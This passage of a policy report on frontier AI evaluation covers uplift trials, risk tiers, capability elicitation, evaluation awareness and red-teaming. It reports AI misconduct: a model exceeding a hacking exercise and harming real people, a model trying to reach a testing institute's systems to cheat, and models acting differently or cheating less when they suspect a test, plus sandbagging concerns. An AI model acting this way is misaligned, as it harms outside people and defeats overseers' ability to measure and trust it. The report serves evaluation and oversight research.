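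### What uplift trials have found

The Code lists human uplift studies as one possible evaluation method but does not require them. The strongest design is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the model, so that the groups should otherwise be similar.

#### Laboratory work by novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the latest large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had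 produced each sample.

Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, or they might have more than doubled it. One more success in the LLM group would have made the two rates nearly equal.

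The interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had assumed success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The LLM group appeared to do better on measures of partial progress. In cell culture, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The LLM group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

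One explanation for the disappointing result was that novices lacked hands-on skill, which is hard to teach through text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested this explanation using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In a DNA assembly task, 56 people in the LLM group appeared to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 succeeded. The notebooks showed that 29 of the 56 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

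Wrong advice from the models therefore probably explains part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a provider should not treat the 2025 result as evidence that a current model is safe.

#### Work on a computer

Uplift was much clearer in a study that involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. People with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study was only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between the two conditions.

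Novices with LLMs outscored experts using the internet on three of the four task sets the experts had attempted. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that many participants did not know how to use the models well. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports that novices averaged about 5% accuracy without LLMs and 17% with them. Those rounded averages give a ratio of about 3.4 rather than 4.16, but either way the novices with LLMs still got most answers wrong.

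The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from such results that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the gap between their ratios is only a rough estimate of that difference, but it is large enough that a provider should test the planning and practical stages of a scenario separately.

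#### Planning an attack

Amazon's controlled study, by Gupta and colleagues, is larger than either of these, with 527 participants, but assessed only written plans. Some participants planned with the model from the start, while others used only public tools such as a search engine. Part of the second group then revised their plans with the model's help. The researchers counted uplift as material only if at least one measure improved in both comparisons, by at least 10% of its scale and with statistical significance at the 5% level.

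Of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plans, only the radiological ones met this test. Amazon then trained the model to address the problems found and updated its content filters. In follow-up tests the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Requiring an improvement in both comparisons reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real danger. For example, the model improved some operational parts of existing chemical plans, but this did not count as material uplift. The researchers also applied a strict statistical correction for multiple comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks and argue that safety researchers should worry more about missing a danger than raising a false alarm.

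#### Time and cost

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing training and the planned release, so they cannot run such a trial for every model.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used for each release are still reliable. This would work only if the provider could tighten safeguards when a trial found a problem, so it would not work for a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

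### Setting risk tiers before seeing the results

A provider can act on a measurement only if it has decided what counts as too much. For each of the four specified risks, the Code requires providers to define risk tiers, which are levels of capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the model has not yet reached. For other risks, a provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

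A tier defined as "significant help to an attacker" would be hard to measure. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers a more precise tier for cyber offence, based on a scenario in which a model carries out damaging attacks on its own, at no greater cost than hiring human experts. A model reaches the tier if it can succeed half the time on offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An outside tester could check whether a model had reached this threshold, though METR does not present it as the correct one for every company.

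Providers need a tier above the model's current level so they can prepare for it. The Code requires them to describe in advance the safeguards each tier would need, and to estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier they have already reached. They must also apply a safety margin, because testing may understate what the model can do, the model may improve later and safeguards may fail. In METR's example, a provider might start adding safeguards when its model could solve six-hour challenges.

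The trials show why providers should set the threshold before seeing the results. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that might matter in a safety study. By that standard, the laboratory trial was reassuring about mid-2025 models, since its whole confidence interval lay below 5. A provider that had set its limit at a twofold increase could not have ruled out that the models exceeded it. A provider that chose between the two limits after seeing the data could reach whichever conclusion suited its release schedule.

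Choosing the measure after collecting the data causes the same problem. Amazon's data would have triggered an alarm in all four areas if the deciding test had been expert-level instruction, but in only one under the rule for material uplift. Gupta and colleagues recommend setting criteria before collecting data, to prevent researchers from rationalising the results later.

The Code only partly ensures that a provider settles its tiers before seeing test results. The provider must confirm its framework, including the tiers, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before placing it on the market. Those deadlines depend on notification and release rather than on testing, so a provider could see early results first. A dated plan lodged with an outside body would be more convincing. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep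 such plans in secure registers, because publishing test details could help an attacker.

### How planning fails

#### Vague thresholds

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the frameworks of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions. Two people applying such a threshold to the same test result can disagree about whether the model has crossed it.

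#### Thresholds that move

A company may be tempted to raise a threshold as its model approaches it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks, without clearly explaining why. This does not prove that they did so to release a particular model, since there can be good reasons for a change. Gupta and colleagues, for example, expect to recalibrate their own thresholds as models improve. But outsiders cannot judge whether a change was justified unless the company records what it changed and why.

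The Code requires such a record for every update, and the provider must give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. A cautious provider would also keep the old threshold for any model it had begun testing before the change.

A threshold can also drift without anyone rewriting it if the provider measures risk against other companies' models. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of this kind, which compared how much the company's model, Beam, and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial covered one pathogen, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result.

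This comparison measures how much danger one more release adds, but not how much help people now get from AI overall. Suppose each of five successive models makes an attacker 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the one before. Each release would look like a modest step, but the fifth model would make success about 7.6 times as likely as it was before the first. Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks that measured risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Keeping a comparison group without AI in every trial would show the total increase.

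#### Dangers on no list

Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on familiar categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and included no process for detecting new threats. The review scored only written commitments, so some companies may do more open-ended testing than they have committed to. But where a law enforces only what the framework contains, a company could stop that extra testing without breaking any commitment.

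The Code requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of its abilities. Providers must also take account of serious incidents, near misses and what they learn from monitoring models after release. In practice, this means reserving some of the testers' time for work without a checklist and giving them a way to add new dangers to the test plan.

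A danger that nobody foresaw will have no threshold, so the provider will have to judge the first case on its merits. The provider can then write a scenario and set a tier for that danger before testing its next model.

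## Drawing out what the model can do

A risk tier is useful only if the provider has a reliable score to compare with it, and that score depends heavily on how the provider runs the test. A model that fails a hacking task in one short attempt may solve it with better software, more time or a second try. Evaluators call drawing out a model's full capabilities "elicitation", and testing that makes a model look less capable than it is "under-elicitation".

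The US state laws leave testing methods largely to each provider's framework. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets a more detailed standard for the EU in Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter, which is available from the European Commission.

### What Appendix 3 requires

Appendix 3 governs the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete at least before placing a model on the market. The lighter tests that a provider runs during development, many of them automated, do not have to meet the appendix's requirements.

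Appendix 3.1 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In a capability test, internal validity means the score reflects the model's ability rather than a fault in the test. External validity means the result also holds outside the test, for example when a real attacker uses the model. Reproducibility means another team gets a similar result when it repeats the test.

Appendix 3.2 requires providers to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the provider's risk scenarios and test the model under the conditions in which people will use it. The Code's examples of suitable techniques include changing the prompts, tools and computation, and training the model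 further. Because the standard is tied to the state of the art, it rises as methods improve, without any amendment to the Code.

Appendix 3.4 covers staff and resources. The evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so a biology test needs biologists as well as machine-learning engineers. The Code gives three indicative qualifications, any of which can be enough:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
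- having designed a published evaluation method for that risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

The team also needs adequate computing power and engineering support. It needs information such as past test results and the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, the team also needs access to the model's internal activity and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

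The Code requires enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an adequate period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. A provider might justify less time for a familiar test, and a new test could take longer.

Providers that cannot spare four working weeks after training can start testing an earlier version, but the results may not hold for the final one. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two pre-release versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A provider that starts early should therefore repeat the most important tests on the final version.

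### Removing refusals

A model that refuses a task on a capability test scores the same as one that cannot do it. Evaluators therefore start with a helpful-only version, which has had no refusal training, and switch off filters that would block its answers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards of released models. Evaluators need separate tests to check whether those safeguards work.

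The Code requires access to a helpful-only version only "if it exists", so a provider does not have to build one. Without one, the team must use the version with the fewest safeguards, and a little further training can remove much of the protection that remains. If the model's weights are downloadable, the test should also include this training, because any competent misuser could do the same.

### Matching the misuser and the tools

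A model usually works inside a scaffold, the software that organises its planning, runs its tools and returns the results. The choice of scaffold can change a model's test score by more than the difference between two generations of models.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks, which involve web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting in a simple loop. Another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before starting. For Claude Opus 4.7, scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points on the harder tasks. The simple loop had a somewhat different set of tools, so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole gap.

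On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points. A provider therefore cannot assume that a scaffold tuned for its last model will suit its next one. Starace also cites earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a set of programming tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

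To meet the Code's minimum, the provider must first decide how skilled and well funded the misuser in its scenario is. Stelling and colleagues scored one company's framework 75% on this point. The framework linked elicitation effort to attackers' resources and listed methods such as fine-tuning and setups with several cooperating models, but did not specify the resources it assumed attackers had. Without that information, an auditor cannot judge whether the testers did enough.

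To match normal use, the provider must test the model with the tools it will have after release. It must consider every integration it has planned for the model, as well as those it knows of for similar models, unless it can rule out its own model being used in similar ways. If rival coding assistants can run commands on a user's computer, a test that only lets the model write text would probably understate the danger.

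Giving a model realistic tools can make the test itself dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, with the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Live internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. The Code requires providers to protect the model when they give evaluators this kind of access, but a test with live tools also needs safeguards for people outside it.

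### Attempts and computation

Models read and write text in tokens, so evaluators usually limit computation by setting a maximum number of tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues raised these limits far above the norm for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and let the models submit more than one answer.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain from the higher limit (points) | Gain from repeated answers (points) |
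|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

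The two kinds of gain overlap, so they cannot be added together. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On the two software tests, the usual limits were already high. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two tests when the limit rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

Scores on hacking tests depend strongly on how much computation the model can use. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern for two longer simulated attacks, with no plateau.

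Extra computation does not help on every task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), bigger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not meaningfully improve scores on a test of defensive security work. On the defensive test, models often used the extra budget to run more searches after they had already missed the key piece of evidence.

Repeated attempts can matter as much as longer ones. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

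1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 64% chance in 20. Some providers already score tests over several attempts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the Code's requirements with company reports, lists results over five attempts for weapons-risk tests and flexible token limits for cyber tests.

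An attacker benefits more from repeated attempts if they can tell which one worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 points when they did not. A hacker often gets this feedback at once because the attack either gains access or fails. A novice following a laboratory protocol may wait days for a result and still not know what went wrong. A provider should therefore choose the number of attempts and the feedback for each scenario it tests.

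Cost rarely justifies a low token limit. At 50 million tokens, UK AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. In most of their weapons scenarios, Amazon's researchers assumed a lone attacker had a budget of $7,500, which would pay for 750 runs at the average price. Testing costs more because evaluators must run many tasks several times, but five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost only about $3,550.

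### Inspecting the runs

Appendix 3.4 requires an engineering budget large enough to inspect results and fix software bugs or refusals that may have lowered the score. In Starace's study, a fault in the connection to the models' provider stopped some runs early. The gap between scaffolds for Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks was 14 points when those runs were counted as wrong answers and 28 points when they were excluded. The fault mainly affected the two better scaffolds, so an evaluator who looked only at the totals would have underestimated both the model and the value of elicitation.

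A fault in a test can also make success impossible. UK AISI once set up a cyber test incorrectly, so no model could have solved it. The model being tested tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. Without an inspection, the evaluators would have recorded only that the model had failed a hacking task.

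Evaluators should inspect successes as well, because a model that finds the answer key or exploits a scoring error has not shown the ability being tested. Unexpectedly low scores also deserve a close look, though they do not prove that something broke. In UK AISI's data, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### An example from first score to best score

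UK AISI measures a model's hacking ability by its time horizon, the length of task it has an 80% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. One recent frontier model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when its limit increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task.

METR's example framework, described in the previous section, sets its cyber tier at tasks that take a human expert eight hours. UK AISI did not apply that tier, but applying it here shows how the two scores would affect a provider. Both scores are below eight hours, so neither would require the stronger safeguards. Judging by the first score, the model's time horizon would have to grow twelvefold to reach the tier, while judging by the second, it would only have to double.

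UK AISI had earlier estimated, using the lower limit, that the time horizon of frontier models doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a successor would reach the tier in about 17 months if the current model's horizon were 40 minutes, but in less than five months if it were four hours. A provider that relied on the 40-minute score could start preparing safeguards a year too late.

For the most capable models, the choice of token limit changes the result. UK AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the time horizon at the frontier from roughly two hours to 14, which is enough to move a model from below an eight-hour tier to well above it.

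METR's tier requires only a 50% success rate, so a model that completes 80% of 14-hour tasks clearly reaches it. The two-hour score is harder to interpret, because a model that completes 80% of two-hour tasks might also complete half of much longer ones. UK AISI says the longest task in its set takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

### When the best score is still too low

A provider can follow every step in Appendix 3 and still underestimate what its model can do. A failed run shows only that the model did not do the task with that setup, and another setup might work. Attackers may also have months after release to improve their methods, while the provider had 20 business days.

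One warning sign is a score that is still rising when the computation runs out. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Growth here means the number of percentage points that a model's score would gain from ten times as much computation if it kept rising at the same rate. Growth below one point is treated as a sign that the score has nearly levelled off. Suppose a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. Dividing the 3-point gain by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives growth of about 10 points, so the evaluator has not found the model's limit. On the institute's shorter hacking tasks, all ten models tested still had growth above one point at 50 million tokens.

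Low token limits distort results most on the hardest tasks. UK AISI found that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these often matter most for a dangerous-capability tier. The institute's simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

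The same problem affects the forecasts that the Code requires providers to make of when a model will pass the next tier. Among models released over the previous year, UK AISI found that time horizons grew about 60% faster when it measured them with 50 million tokens rather than 2.5 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A provider that keeps its old token limit to keep scores comparable may underestimate both the current model and the rate of progress.

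A levelled-off curve does not prove that a model has reached its limit either. McFadyen and colleagues caution that weak gains may reflect their setup, and that another scaffold or set of tools could produce larger ones. A test can also become too easy to measure a model's limits. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of UK AISI's longest hacking tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so the institute could not tell how much more they could do.

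The safety margin the Code requires is meant to cover this uncertainty, and the measurements above give some idea of how large it should be. A margin of a few percentage points would not have covered the effect of changing the scaffold in Starace's study. A provider can defend its margin more easily if, instead of a single score, it reports scores at several levels of computation and how fast the score is rising at the highest level.

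### When the model recognises a test

Each step so far has assumed that the model is trying to succeed. That assumption is less safe when the model recognises that it is probably in a test, which is known as evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes two possible effects. The model may underperform on a capability test (sandbagging), which could hide a dangerous ability. It may also behave better than it would in real use, which mainly distorts evaluations of alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended.

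Evaluation awareness, where a model suspects it is being tested, is now very common in some tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in the institute's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

That figure measures how often the model considered the possibility. It does not show that the model was sure or acted differently as a result. It also does not show that the model can reliably tell tests from real use, since it might suspect a test in ordinary work too. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of awareness across 37 open models and found that only one of 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated. A model that scores high on one measure may therefore score low on another.

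#### Effects on behaviour

There is good evidence that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In a 2025 experiment described in *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, September 25*, models trained not to scheme seemed better behaved partly for this reason. When researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' written reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Adding such signs to other runs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

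peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simpler comparison with one task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for the older Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, but the change was large.

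It is harder to measure how much evaluation awareness affects a provider's own results. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, or whether they made the model look better or worse. The objection is fair, because a reader cannot correct a result for a bias of unknown size and direction.

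Experts can disagree about how to explain the same results. Anthropic and UK AISI investigated the hacking incident and both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

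#### Effects on measured capability

None of these results shows that awareness of being tested lowered a capability score. Fable 5.2 cheated less when it read that it was in a benchmark, but did not lose the ability to cheat. UK AISI's 96% figure comes from an alignment evaluation and does not show that Mythos 5.2 hid any skill in hacking or biology.

A model cannot solve a hard task just because it recognises that it is being tested, so a genuine success remains good evidence of ability. A failure could mean that the model lacked the ability or that it withheld effort. Test awareness therefore matters most when a provider uses a low score to argue that a model is below a risk tier.

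At the start of 2026, there was still no evidence of spontaneous sandbagging. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes underperform when told to, but found no evidence that they tried to do so on their own. That report predates Mythos 5.2 by almost a year, so it offers only limited reassurance about current models. For now, ordinary under-elicitation is the better-documented cause of capability scores that are too low.

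#### What evaluators do about it

Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that tools and data need to look realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that search for misbehaviour. Real use gives a model fewer clues of being tested, but a provider can observe real use only after the model has begun working.

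Evaluators can also measure the effect of test awareness directly by running the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. A large difference shows that the result depends on whether the model treats the task as a test. Evaluators with access to the model's internal activity can also look for signs of test awareness that do not appear in its written reasoning. To check for sandbagging, they can train the model further on similar tasks and see whether its score rises sharply, or run blind tests with planted abilities.

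Evaluators should also be careful not to explain away bad behaviour. Mythos 5 attacked real people in the hacking incident, and in later simulations of it, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model gave invalid reasons for this belief, and that it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

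Good behaviour deserves less weight when a model suspects it is being tested. *Where We Are on Evaluation Awareness* reports that this was METR's main concern about the alignment assessment in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, since artificial temptations to misbehave reveal less when a model can recognise them.

These checks may become less effective. OpenAI found that reasoning about such features of a situation increased while it trained o3 and later models to be more capable, so awareness of being tested can grow without anyone training for it. Evaluators often detect this awareness by reading the model's chain of thought. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. A provider that relies on a low score should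 therefore keep the full transcripts and record which checks for sandbagging it ran, because a chain of thought with no mention of a test is weak evidence that the model did not recognise one.

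## Running the red-team exercise and reading its results

Red-teamers choose their own attacks, so two teams given the same model can report very different failures. A provider can still decide in advance what the team may attack, who is on it, how it records each attempt and what happens to its findings.

### Setting the scope

Cybersecurity red teams start from rules of engagement, a written agreement on which systems the testers may attack, which methods they may use and whom they must alert when something goes wrong. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to do the same. They also recommend a preparatory stage in which the team works out what each part of the system is worth and how likely an attacker is to exploit it.

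For a frontier model, the agreement should name the exact version, the tools it can use and the safeguards that are switched on. If a count combines failures of a helpful-only version with failures of the released product, it doesn't accurately describe either version.

The provider must also decide whether to test only the model or the whole system around it. Article 55 refers to adversarial testing "of the model", which a company could read as excluding the rest of the system. Majumdar and colleagues argue for a much wider exercise, from the first idea for a product to its retirement. At the start, for instance, the team would ask whether the job needs AI at all and what the system must never do. Sinha and colleagues reach a similar view because attackers target the weakest point, whether it is in the model or in ordinary software. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe when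 combined.

### Choosing the testers

A company's own staff can start red-teaming early, test unreleased versions and report their findings directly to the people who train the model, but they may share those people's blind spots. Majumdar and colleagues cite research in which most employee red-teamers had limited knowledge of languages, cultures, history, law or ethics.

Testing for technical dangers requires outside specialists. Sinha and colleagues suggest chemists or virologists for weapons risks, and psychologists or sociologists for harm to users' mental health. A skilled hacker may get a model to produce a laboratory protocol, but it takes a virologist to judge whether the protocol would work.

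Paid crowds and public events bring in more testers and a wider variety of them, including people who speak languages the company's staff do not. This matters because most testing is still in English. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes JailBench, a Chinese-language benchmark that exposed serious weaknesses English-centred data sets had missed.

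Testers who spend their days getting models to produce violent or abusive material can suffer psychological harm, as content moderators do. Sinha and colleagues advise providers to limit this exposure and offer recovery services.

### Instructions, scoring and repair

Good instructions give testers a goal, a time limit and a definition of success, and let them choose the method. Testers should also log their failed attempts, which are needed to calculate the attack success rate (the share of attempts that got the model to misbehave).

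Srivastava and colleagues warn that this rate comes from one session and may differ in the next, so evaluators should repeat the exercise and report the spread. The rate also depends on the choice of prompts. A bank's chatbot might do well against attacks unrelated to banking but badly against banking-specific ones. A 2% rate from one team and a 5% rate from another are therefore weak evidence of which model is safer, unless both teams used the same prompts, number of attempts and judge.

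The judge is often another AI model, because people cannot read every answer. Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when dangerous answers are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are dangerous, and the judge catches 90% of dangerous answers but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag nine dangerous answers and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged answers will be dangerous. Someone with the right expertise still has to read the flagged answers, and a sample of the others to estimate how many dangerous answers the judge missed.

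Majumdar and colleagues say the provider should then track each problem, rank it by risk, repair it and check that the repair has not caused a new one. For example, a model retrained to refuse dangerous chemistry questions may start refusing to help with chemistry homework.

Many weaknesses of AI models have no complete fix, so Sinha and colleagues recommend recording each weakness as a class and each successful attack as an instance of that class. A retrained model that refuses the exact prompts from the first round may have learned only those prompts, so testers should write new attacks of the same class and withhold some from the people doing the retraining.

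### Human and automated red-teaming

In automated red-teaming, one AI model typically writes attacks, reads the target's answers and tries again. Srivastava and colleagues describe manual red-teaming as slow, costly and inconsistent, and automation as a way to test more often and more widely, but they favour combining the two. They cite Microsoft, which concluded after red-teaming 100 generative AI products that automation widened coverage but human oversight remained indispensable.

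One of the few direct comparisons of automated and manual red-teaming comes from Crucible, a website where people try to break AI systems in set challenges. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Automation did best on problems suited to systematic search. On some problems that needed creative reasoning, successful manual attempts were often about five times faster than successful automated ones.

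Only 5.2% of the users automated their attacks, and they may already have been more skilled, so the gap probably overstates what automation adds. The challenges also had definite answers, so a program could check immediately whether an attack had succeeded. Many dangers allow no such check. For example, a program can generate thousands of suspicious answers about a pathogen, but it cannot determine which ones would help a real attacker unless the judge can evaluate the biology.

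Human testers still do better than automated attacks against some defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition with more than 500 participants, who broke every defence they faced. It makes sense for people to look for new kinds of failure and for automated systems to explore variations of each one. Providers can then rerun the automated attacks on every new version of the model, which would be too expensive with human testers.

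### Standards for testing

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Standards bodies have so far supplied only some of these.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk. A company could follow both without red-teaming a particular model. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) is more relevant because it gives an overview of how to test AI systems. Another part of that series covers red-teaming specifically, but it was still in development in 2025.

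In the United States, NIST's Generative AI Profile (2024) suggests red-teaming, among other actions, and a January 2025 NIST draft gives guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. A 2026 draft covers automated benchmarks. All of this guidance is voluntary, and none of it sets a pass mark for a red-team exercise.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act. The Commission's original request covered high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, not general-purpose models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has published guidance ranging from *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) to a report on managing advanced cyber risks (2026). Its documents are useful but are not formal standards, and its members are among the companies that would have to follow them.

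One reason for the gap, according to Majumdar and colleagues, is that specialists do not agree on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red-teaming. Until they do, Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice is the closest thing to a common protocol, but it sets only the qualities a test must have and lets the provider decide the steps. A provider can best meet Article 55 by writing its own procedure in enough detail for another team to repeat it, and by recording every departure from it.

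### What a clean result proves

Suppose a team makes n independent attempts and none succeeds. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures if users sent 10 million similar requests.

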